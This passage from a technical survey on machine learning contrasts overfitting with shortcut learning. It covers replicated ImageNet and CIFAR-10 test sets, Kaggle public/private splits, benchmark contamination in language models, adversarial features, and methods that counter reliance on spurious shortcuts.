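Each input x has 10,000 coordinates, which play the role of features. Each is zero with probability 99.9%, so about ten are active at a time. The model compresses the input to two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

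h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two numbers cannot represent 10,000 features separately, but few features are active at once, so several can share those two numbers with limited interference. Researchers call this superposition.

With few training examples, the features were scattered in the plane of h, but the examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon. The model had given each example its own direction, which Henighan and colleagues describe as using single data points as features. With many examples, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the rest. Between these extremes the arrangement was messy, and test loss rose to a peak before falling again. This is double descent with increasing dataset size, and here it occurs without any wrong labels.

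Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the three regimes, although in these runs the shared features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. In further experiments, the switch to shared features came once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training set, and varying the strength of weight decay did not change when this happened. Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000. The model represented that example with its own direction alongside four shared features, so one network can contain both kinds of feature.

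Henighan and colleagues describe a "naive mechanistic theory" in which overfitting consists of using data points as features. They leave open whether it applies to real networks.

### Separating weights by loss curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) looks for memorisation in the weights instead of the activations. It measures the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the average training loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Curvature is high in directions that support a feature most examples share, because a small change affects most of them. A change in a direction that serves one memorised example may greatly affect that example but hardly alter the average. If the loss rises by 1 on that example alone, the average over 50,000 examples rises by only 0.00002.

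The paper's method removes the low-curvature directions from a trained Transformer's weights and keeps the high-curvature ones. In language models, this strongly reduced word-for-word recitation of training text while the output remained coherent. In image classifiers, it suppressed memorisation and improved validation accuracy. Because the method changes the weights, these results show that the models relied on the removed directions to recall memorised examples.

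The same edit most harmed arithmetic and answering factual questions from memory, but left logical reasoning without numbers and answering questions from a supplied text largely intact. Low curvature therefore does not distinguish overfitting features from useful ones. A correct fact that matters for only a few training examples can depend on low-curvature directions just as a wrong label can, although recalling the fact helps on new questions.

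## Replicated test sets: telling overfitting from a change in the data

Probes and edits can reveal what a network has memorised, but researchers still judge whether it overfits mainly by its score on an i.i.d. test set. That score is reliable only if the test set had no influence on the model. Popular benchmarks no longer meet this condition, because for years researchers have kept the designs that did well on the same published test images. They can check whether this has inflated the scores by collecting new images in the same way and retesting the models. If accuracy falls, the models may have overfitted to the old test set, or the new images may be harder.

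### Three parts of a drop in accuracy

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate these explanations. Let S be the original test set, drawn from a distribution D, and let S′ be the new one, drawn from D′. For any model,

error on S′ − error on S = (error on D − error on S) + (error on D′ − error on D) + (error on S′ − error on D′)

- The **adaptivity gap**, error on D − error on S, is the amount by which the original test score flatters the model because researchers used that test set to choose it.
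- The **distribution gap**, error on D′ − error on D, is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images.
- The **sampling gap**, error on S′ − error on D′, comes from chance in drawing the new images. With 10,000 of them, it is at most about 1 percentage point at 95% confidence.

Overfitting to the training set raises the error on both test sets, so it does not by itself create a difference between them. The exception is when a test set contains near-copies of training images, because a network can score well on those copies by memorising the originals.

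The adaptivity gap depends on how many models researchers try and how large the test set is. Suppose that 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make their mistakes independently. The best will score about 91% on a test set of 10,000 images, but about 98% on a test set of 100. Real models share many of their mistakes, so choosing the best one inflates its score less.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

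CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords. For an earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set from the same collection, matching the mix of keywords within each class. The mix affects what the images show. For example, the most common keyword for aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 is "stealth_bomber". One researcher did the job of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates, and another removed unclear ones. They also removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifier on the new images until the set of about 2,000 was complete.

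For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr for images uploaded at about the same time as the originals, then paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to select the images that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The main new test set, ImageNetV2, has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes, chosen so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

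Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than the sampling gap allows. The ranking of the models hardly changed, as these examples show:

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
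| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

### What the slope indicates

Straight lines fit the results well. In percentages,

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
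- ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

By the first formula, a model that scores 90% on the original CIFAR-10 test set gets about 79% on the new one, and a model that scores 95% gets about 88%. A 5-point lead on the old images therefore grows to more than 8 points on the new ones.

Overfitting to the test set should have the opposite effect, because later models have generally been through more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If half of each gain came from chance features of those images, a one-point gain would shrink to half a point on comparable new images, and the slope would be 0.5. In the extreme case, accuracy on new images would stop rising. Recht and colleagues found no such diminishing returns, so they attribute the drops mainly to the distribution gap.

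The slope doesn't exclude every kind of test-set overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning might make all the models lose the same number of points, which would lower the line without changing its slope. Harder images can also steepen the line without any overfitting. In the paper's simple illustrative model, each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and accuracy is Φ of a score that rises with skill and falls with average difficulty. Images that lower every classifier's score by 0.5 turn accuracies of 90% and 95% into about 78% and 87%, so the lead grows from 5 points to 9. This effect could hide a small amount of overfitting to the test set.

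Recht and colleagues had direct evidence that the choice of images matters. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, all correctly labelled but with higher selection frequencies. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average on the main set, which had an average selection frequency of 0.73. It fell by 3.2 points on a set with an average frequency of 0.85, and rose by 2.1 points on the set of the most frequently selected images, which had an average of 0.93.

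### A bias in the replica

The main set was harder than the original even though Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two on selection frequency. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching had failed because Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from only about ten workers.

Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, and coins in pile B are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match pile A, keeps only the coins from pile B that landed heads every time. The two groups now have identical records, but the coins from pile B are still fair, and flipping them another ten times would reveal it.

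Most candidate images on Flickr had a lower true selection frequency than the ImageNet images, which had already been through a selection process. If seven out of ten workers selected an image, that result was therefore more likely to overstate the true frequency for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image. In a simplified model with one illustrative choice of settings and ten workers per image, the replica's selection frequencies are a mixture of 71% from the intended distribution and 29% from the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share falls to 9%.

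Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the selection frequencies with 40 workers per image. The averages were 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. The teams used somewhat different procedures, including different checks on workers, but the bias also appeared in the original data. Matching with five workers per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

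They then estimated how accurate the models would be on new images whose true selection frequencies matched the originals:

| Method | Remaining gap in points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 |
| Reweighting by the new measurements | 5.7 |
| The same, with a standard correction for bias (the jackknife) | 4.6 |
| Statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

About 8 of the 11.7 points thus come from a flaw in the replication. The remaining 3.6 may include some overfitting to the test set, but may also reflect other differences between the images. For example, workers' ideas of what belongs in a class may have changed over the years. The original images passed both the old and the new selection, while the new images passed only the new one.

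The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. Engstrom and colleagues found that it lowered the ImageNet slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. A one-point gain on the original test set now corresponds to a gain of about one point on the new one, rather than more than one, so there is still no sign of diminishing returns. They did not analyse CIFAR-10, where the slope was much steeper.

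Scoring may also explain part of the drop. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, note that many photographs show several objects, but the benchmark accepts only one label. By their count, about 48% of the ImageNetV2 images and 16% of the original images have more than one valid label. With the usual scoring, 315 models lost roughly 6 to 14 points on the new images. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than 1. However, the two sets of extra labels come from different annotation projects, and an earlier study of 1,000 images from each set found a much smaller difference, 34.4% against 30.0%. This explanation may also overlap with Engstrom's, since workers may be less likely to select a cluttered photograph.

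### Kaggle competitions

A cleaner test for overfitting to a test set requires two test sets from exactly the same distribution. Kaggle competitions provide them by dividing each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Participants receive all the examples without labels, and during the competition they see only their scores on the public part. Scores on the private part decide the winner. With a random split there is no distribution gap, so any systematic advantage on the public part is an adaptivity gap.

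Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions and almost 250,000 test examples in each part. In most of the 34, public and private accuracy differed on average by no more than 2 percentage points, and private accuracy was higher about as often as public accuracy.

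Five competitions had larger differences, but each had a likely explanation other than overfitting. One did not have an i.i.d. split. Three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and recordings from one person resemble each other, so the test set was effectively much smaller than it looked.

Overfitting should be strongest among the submissions with the highest public scores. Among the top 10% in one large competition, public accuracy exceeded private accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. Statistical tests also detected more differences between the two scores than chance would produce, but in large test sets even a tiny difference is detectable. Roelofs and colleagues found similar results in the 86 competitions with other scoring rules, although they could not calculate the role of chance in them.

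Roelofs and colleagues conclude that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary work with a held-out test set, and suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Two possible reasons are that researchers evaluate only a small and fairly similar selection of the models they could build, and that they learn little from each evaluation. Recht and colleagues mention the Ladder, an algorithm by Blum and Hardt that protects competitions by restricting the feedback from each evaluation, and note that researchers may unintentionally follow something like it.

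### Test questions in the training data

Kaggle keeps its test labels secret, but language models train on huge amounts of text from the web, where the questions and answers of public benchmarks are often available. If a test question was in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may have memorised the answer, so a correct answer is no longer evidence of generalisation.

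A small experiment in *CoEval* (2026) shows how to measure the effect. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 200 questions from a public science benchmark. It then answered all 200 correctly, but only 74% of 100 fresh questions on the same subject. Fine-tuning explains only part of this 26-point gap, because the model had scored higher on the public questions even before fine-tuning, at 62.5% against 53%. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves about 16 points for memorisation. The model also learned something general, since its accuracy on the fresh questions rose by 21 points.

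Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the approach of Recht and colleagues to GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with the same number of solution steps and similar answers. Other people who tried to pick out one new problem mixed with four old ones were right 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more new problems than old ones.

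Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and whole families of models showed a gap at almost every size. Models with a larger gap also tended to assign higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests partial memorisation, but the relationship explained only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36). *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such a gap could also come from imperfect matching between the old and new problems or from overfitting to the style of the old ones, and that scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

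The best models of 2024 showed little or no gap on GSM1k. Their developers may have removed the test problems from the training data, or the models may have seen the problems and also learned to solve new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a gap, and a developer would be unlikely to clean the data for only one model. Even models with a clear gap could solve many new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

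### Contamination in 2026

More recent tests, on programming tasks, have found larger gaps. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, which an AI agent has to fix by editing the code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised these projects without changing how the software works. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the fault. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming caused the largest drop of any single change.

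Disguised code might be harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on problems that arose after the models' release. The disguise did not lower the success rate on these problems, although the agents needed more steps. This suggests that the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from losing familiar cues. In a separate test, the models saw parts of a problem description but none of the code. Each model produced specific details that the description had not revealed for more than 65% of the problems, and parts of the actual solution or its tests for more than 18%.

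*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. The success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Unlike Chen's study, this comparison does not control for the possibility that the changed tasks are harder.

The paper also has more direct evidence, from base models, which are language models before developers fine-tune them to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. In one case, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the next four problems of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, in their original order, including a spelling mistake. The researchers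 counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it along with the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
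| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjusted scores can underestimate or overestimate true ability. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval is only 3.7%, though the model could probably solve some of the leaked problems without having seen them. A model may also have memorised questions that it did not write out, and these still count in its favour.

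### How much exposure changes a score

Finding a test question in a model's training data does not show how much it raised the model's score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect with 2,048 invented programming tasks. Each task has four possible answers and nothing to indicate which is right, so a model that has not seen the answer can only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, so for every task one version had seen the answer and the other had not.

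Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The increase depends on the training settings, and a model can often work out the answer to a real test question but not to an invented one, so these figures do not show how much to subtract from a real benchmark score.

The gain largely persisted after changes to the questions. It was 3.2 to 10.3 points after Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to the names and structure of the data. A model can therefore benefit from a memorised answer even when the question looks different. Studies that only reword a benchmark may underestimate contamination, and newly written questions are a stronger test.

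### What keeps an i.i.d. test valid

The margin of error for a rule fixed in advance applies to a test score only if the model does not depend on the test examples. So developers have to keep the test questions, and close copies of them, out of the training data. They also have to limit how often they use the test score to choose between models, or use a test set large enough that those choices matter little.

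Keeping the test set private helps with both. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes only sample questions and a ranking. The paper notes that contamination can sometimes be detected afterwards but cannot be undone. But testing a commercial model means sending it the questions, so even a private test set can leak. Zhang, Da and colleagues kept some GSM1k problems in reserve for this reason.

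The test examples also have to come from the same distribution as the training examples. In their CIFAR-10 paper, Recht and colleagues say that ideally one would collect a large pool of examples and divide it at random into a training set, a test set and a second test set for later use. Once the original pool is gone, even a careful reconstruction can differ from it, as ImageNetV2 did.

This arrangement is rarely possible for language models. Developers do not draw their training text at random from the same pool as the benchmark questions, so a new set of questions is not strictly an i.i.d. test even if no model has seen it. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark built from newly published text, cites evidence that a recent publication date does not guarantee that models have not seen the test questions.

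Researchers can still separate memorisation from a change in difficulty by adding a comparison in which memorisation is impossible. Chen and colleagues used problems newer than the models. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on text from before 2021, when the benchmark did not yet exist. Each model did about equally well on the old and new problems, but such early models solve few problems of either kind, so this is a weak check on difficulty.

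## How overfitting differs from shortcut learning, and how the two combine

Testing on i.i.d. data exposes overfitting, but exposing a shortcut usually requires o.o.d. data. The two failures also differ in whether more data helps, whether independently trained networks make the same errors, and which remedies work.

| | Overfitting | Shortcut learning |
|---|---|---|
| Test that exposes it | I.i.d. test | O.o.d. test where the shortcut no longer matches the label |
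| Effect of more data from the same source | Usually helps | Often no help, and can make the shortcut more likely |
| Errors of independently trained networks | Often different | Largely shared |
| Remedies | More data, early stopping, dropout | Examples that contradict the shortcut, or more weight on the few already in the data |

### More data, shared errors and remedies

A chance match with the labels becomes less likely as the training set grows, but a shortcut matches them because of how the data arose, so new data from the same source confirm it. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* puts a number on this. Suppose that, in the training distribution, a stable signal gives the right label 77.5% of the time and a shortcut gives it 90% of the time. A learner picks whichever makes fewer mistakes on n training examples. The probability that it picks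 the shortcut is at least

1 − exp(−nΔ²/8)

where Δ is twice the difference between the two accuracies, here 0.25. The formula gives 54% for 100 examples and 99% for 600.

A learner can take a shortcut even if it never sees the same example twice and so gains nothing by memorising. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on a stream of fresh examples of the XOR task, in which the label depends on whether two inputs agree. When a simpler feature also correlates with the label, the network fails to learn this rule from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough.

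Attri and Guth found that networks that memorised the same random labels gave different answers on new images, because the answers depended on each network's starting weights. A shortcut, by contrast, is a property of the data, so any network trained on those data can learn it.

Some remedies for overfitting do nothing about shortcuts or make them worse. In the coloured-digit experiment of Li and colleagues, the network learned colour before the digits, so stopping early would have left it relying on colour. Adding random noise to the images also strengthened its reliance on colour, while training with smaller batches weakened it. In logistic regression with the two signals above, the model ends up following the shortcut at any strength of weight decay.

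Examples that contradict the shortcut work better. If a dataset already contains a few of these exceptions, researchers can increase their influence on training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) did this for language tasks by mixing the network's internal representation of each ordinary example with that of an exception from the same class. This raised accuracy on exceptions without lowering it on ordinary examples.

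### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A feature can look meaningless to people and still generalise. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people don't notice, but enough to change a network's answer. Some researchers had attributed them to accidents of the training sample, which would make them a form of overfitting. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this explanation in three steps:

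1. They took a training photograph, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the photograph imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, it looks like a mislabelled dog.
3. They trained a new network on a whole set of such images and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

If the alterations only exploited accidents of the first network, the new one would learn nothing from them about real cats. But it did learn something:

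| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most demanding test. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that relies on visible features will misclassify real dogs as cats. Any correct answers must therefore come from the imperceptible patterns.

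Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label across the distribution, and robust if it still does after the worst small alteration an adversary could make. The patterns in this experiment are useful but not robust. They are generalising features, since they predict the labels of held-out photographs, but like shortcuts, they fail on deliberately altered images.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, likewise concludes that such features are not merely overfitted noise from one training set. It also qualifies the idea that people cannot detect these features. In one experiment, people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them.

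### Replies to Ilyas and colleagues

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that other adversarial examples exploit peculiarities of a single network. A standard attack on one CIFAR-10 network also fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then searched for alterations that fooled the target network but not ten others trained on the same data. These fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a new network only 0.8% of the time.

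Other networks also learned nothing useful from the new kind of alteration. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with fixed new classes, a network trained on standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with only 2.5% for one trained on the new kind. Of the two kinds, therefore, only the patterns that fool many networks carry information about the classes. However, even the network trained on standard examples followed the visible content more often than the imperceptible patterns, assigning 40.4% of test images the class that the relabelling had paired with their true one.

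Nakkiran also built a task in which overfitting alone makes a network vulnerable to small changes in its input. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when a network had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. A network whose training stopped after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels, was robust.

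Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features. They claimed that such features exist, and that removing overfitting would therefore not remove the vulnerability.

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh raised a different objection, that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the new classes were random. This explanation works less well when the new classes are fixed, because the visible features in the original photographs then suggest the wrong class.

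*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the patterns were largely useless to networks that learn from images without labels, while robust features remained useful. The paper calls the patterns shortcuts specific to one way of training. They still aren't overfitting features, because networks trained with labels can use them on new images.

### Why learners take shortcuts

Labels do not specify which property a learner should use, so a network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds may use the background, as Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) note in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. This explains why a network can learn a shortcut, but not why it would learn the shortcut instead of the intended feature.

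One reason is that the shortcut may predict the training labels better. The model with a stable signal and a shortcut shows exactly when this matters for logistic regression with weight decay. Let γ be the correlation between the stable signal and the label, and ρ the correlation between the shortcut and the label in training. Both inputs are +1 or −1. If a solution gives the stable signal the weight w_Z and the shortcut the weight w_S, swapping the two weights lowers the training loss by

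(ρ − γ)(w_Z − w_S) / 2

The swap leaves the weight-decay penalty unchanged. So when ρ is greater than γ, a swap improves any solution that gives more weight to the stable signal, and the best solution gives more weight to the shortcut. With γ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.80, the learned rule follows the shortcut and is right 90% of the time in training. If the shortcut's correlation falls to 0.70 in a new setting, the rule is right 85% of the time, still better than the stable signal's 77.5%. If the correlation reverses to −0.30, the rule is right only 35% of the time.

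When the stable signal is always right, the same learner gives the shortcut some weight but never enough to cause a mistake. Predictivity alone therefore cannot explain why networks rely on backgrounds when the object's shape fully determines the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) adds a second factor, availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input.

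Hermann and colleagues generated examples from two hidden numbers, a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut that was equally or less reliable. They wrote each number into a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction, and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. Both features carry information, so even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut to some extent. They therefore measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did.

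When the features were equally reliable, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even if it was less reliable. For example, networks were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its factor was 64 times that of the core feature. The bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models had little of it, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that wide two-layer networks have the bias when they use ReLU units but not when they are linear.

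The same thing happened with images that each contained a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape gave a clue to the class. An 18-layer convolutional network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was more reliable. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

In practice, a feature's availability can depend partly on its predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became easier to learn as its correlation with the label grew stronger.

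### Why exceptions can be cheaper to fit than the rule

A network may learn to rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature is perfectly reliable and simple to use. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, attribute this to the size of the weights. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that a linear classifier needed larger weights to separate more training examples by a fixed margin. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most examples and the intended features only for the exceptions.

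Let r be the weight norm needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the norm needed to fit all the examples, using the intended features in both cases. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w in the classifier with the largest margin satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r = 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the score for the correct class by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example whose margin was 1. If r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, so reversing the shortcut lowers the score by at most 0.22. A more reliable shortcut has fewer exceptions, which makes r smaller and the shortcut's weight larger.

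Nagarajan and colleagues found another cause in gradient descent itself. Early in training, each example has roughly equal influence, so the many examples that agree with the shortcut outweigh the few that contradict it. The shortcut gains weight immediately, and its share of the output then shrinks very slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. By this formula, the share reached at time 1,000 does not halve until time 1,000,000.

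To isolate this effect, they started with equal numbers of images that agreed with the shortcut and images that contradicted it, then copied the agreeing ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying images does not change how large the weights must be to separate the data, but networks trained on the set with copies still relied more on the shortcut.

### A shortcut supported by memorised exceptions

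Bayat and colleagues study a model in which memorising removes the pressure to learn the intended feature. The label y is +1 or −1, and a background attribute a equals y in 90% of training cases. Each input contains:

- a core feature, close to y
- a shortcut feature, close to a but scaled up by a factor of 5, so that the learner picks it up faster
- many coordinates of random noise, different for every example

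If the task is to tell cows from camels, the core feature is the animal, the shortcut is grass or sand, and the noise is the irrelevant detail in each photograph.

Without the noise coordinates, the learner first uses the background and gets 90% of the training examples right. It misclassifies the remaining 10%, which are cows on sand and camels on grass. These errors push it towards using the animal itself, until it classifies both the ordinary examples and the exceptions correctly.

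With the noise coordinates, the learner starts the same way but then uses each exception's own noise to fit its label. The training loss falls to almost zero, so no errors remain to push the learner towards the core feature. Bayat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear learner of this kind gets every training example right but follows the background on every new one. One condition is that the noise in different examples points in nearly perpendicular directions, so fitting one exception hardly affects the others.

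The expected results for 1,000 examples of each kind are:

| Examples | Background agrees with label | Background contradicts label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 900 of 900 right | 100 of 100 right | 100% |
| I.i.d. test | 900 of 900 right | 0 of 100 right | 90% |
| Correlation removed | 500 of 500 right | 0 of 500 right | 50% |

The learner's accuracy drops 10 points from the training set to the i.i.d. test because of overfitting, and another 40 points because of the shortcut once the correlation disappears. In Feldman's terms, each exception has a memorisation score of 1 and every other example has a score of 0. The mean score is therefore 0.1, which matches the 10-point gap.

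The two losses are connected. A learner that used the background without memorising anything would score 90% in training, 90% on the i.i.d. test and 50% without the correlation. Memorising therefore lowers the test scores only indirectly, by removing the shortcut's errors on the training data. If those errors had remained, the learner would have gone on to learn the core feature and scored 100% on all three.

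More data could help in this case, unlike with a shortcut that has no exceptions. If the number of noise coordinates stays fixed, a large enough training set contains more exceptions than the learner can fit using the noise. The remaining errors would then push the learner towards the core feature, much as extra examples do in Gning and Dohmatob's linear model.

### When example-specific noise helps

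Noise that differs between examples is not always harmful. In a second experiment, Bayat and colleagues fitted a curve to points whose target values contained random errors. Alongside the core feature, each input had example-specific coordinates of varying size:

- **Small coordinates.** The model learned the true curve and used these coordinates to fit the errors in the targets. Its predictions had a sharp spike at each training point but followed the curve elsewhere.
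- **Coordinates ten times larger.** The model relied on them so heavily that it learned the curve only in part.
- **No such coordinates.** The model could fit the errors only by bending the curve itself, and it generalised badly.

Removing the noise coordinates led the learner to the core feature in the cow-and-camel model, where that feature fits every label. Here, removing them led to severe overfitting, because no correct rule can fit the errors in these targets.

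### Training on what a network gets wrong when it has not memorised

The cow-and-camel model stops making training errors because it has memorised the exceptions, but it still makes errors on held-out examples. Bayat and colleagues use these held-out errors in a method called memorisation-aware training. They train two auxiliary networks on random halves of the training set, deliberately encouraging both to rely on shortcuts, and use each to predict the labels of the other half. They then train a new network on the full set, with the held-out predictions built into its loss.

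Let f(x) be the new network's scores for each class and p(x) the held-out probabilities, adjusted to match how often such predictions are right. The training loss is the usual one, but it is computed from

f(x) + log p(x)

instead of from f(x) alone. Suppose the held-out predictions follow the background, which is right 90% of the time. The correct class then starts with a probability of 0.9 on ordinary examples and 0.1 on exceptions. An example's pull on the scores is 1 minus the probability of its correct class. The 900 ordinary examples therefore have a total pull of 900 × 0.1 = 90, and the 100 exceptions have a pull of 100 × 0.9 = 90. The two groups pull the shortcut's weight in opposite directions and cancel out, but both pull the core weight the same way. In standard training, every example starts with a pull of 0.5, so the ordinary examples win by 450 to 50.

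Bayat and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known shortcuts. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and the shortcut is gender. The task in MultiNLI is to decide how two sentences relate, and the shortcut is negation words. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the network is least accurate.

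| Dataset | Average, standard training | Average, new method | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 90.4% | 72.6% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 92.4% | 47.2% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 74.0% |

Average accuracy fell on three of the four datasets because the model gave up a feature that works on most examples. Two other methods scored higher on the worst Waterbirds group, at 90.5% and 90.4%. The figures in the table depend on group labels in the validation set, which the researchers used to choose training settings. Without those labels, worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, but only from 67.2% to 68.1% on CivilComments.

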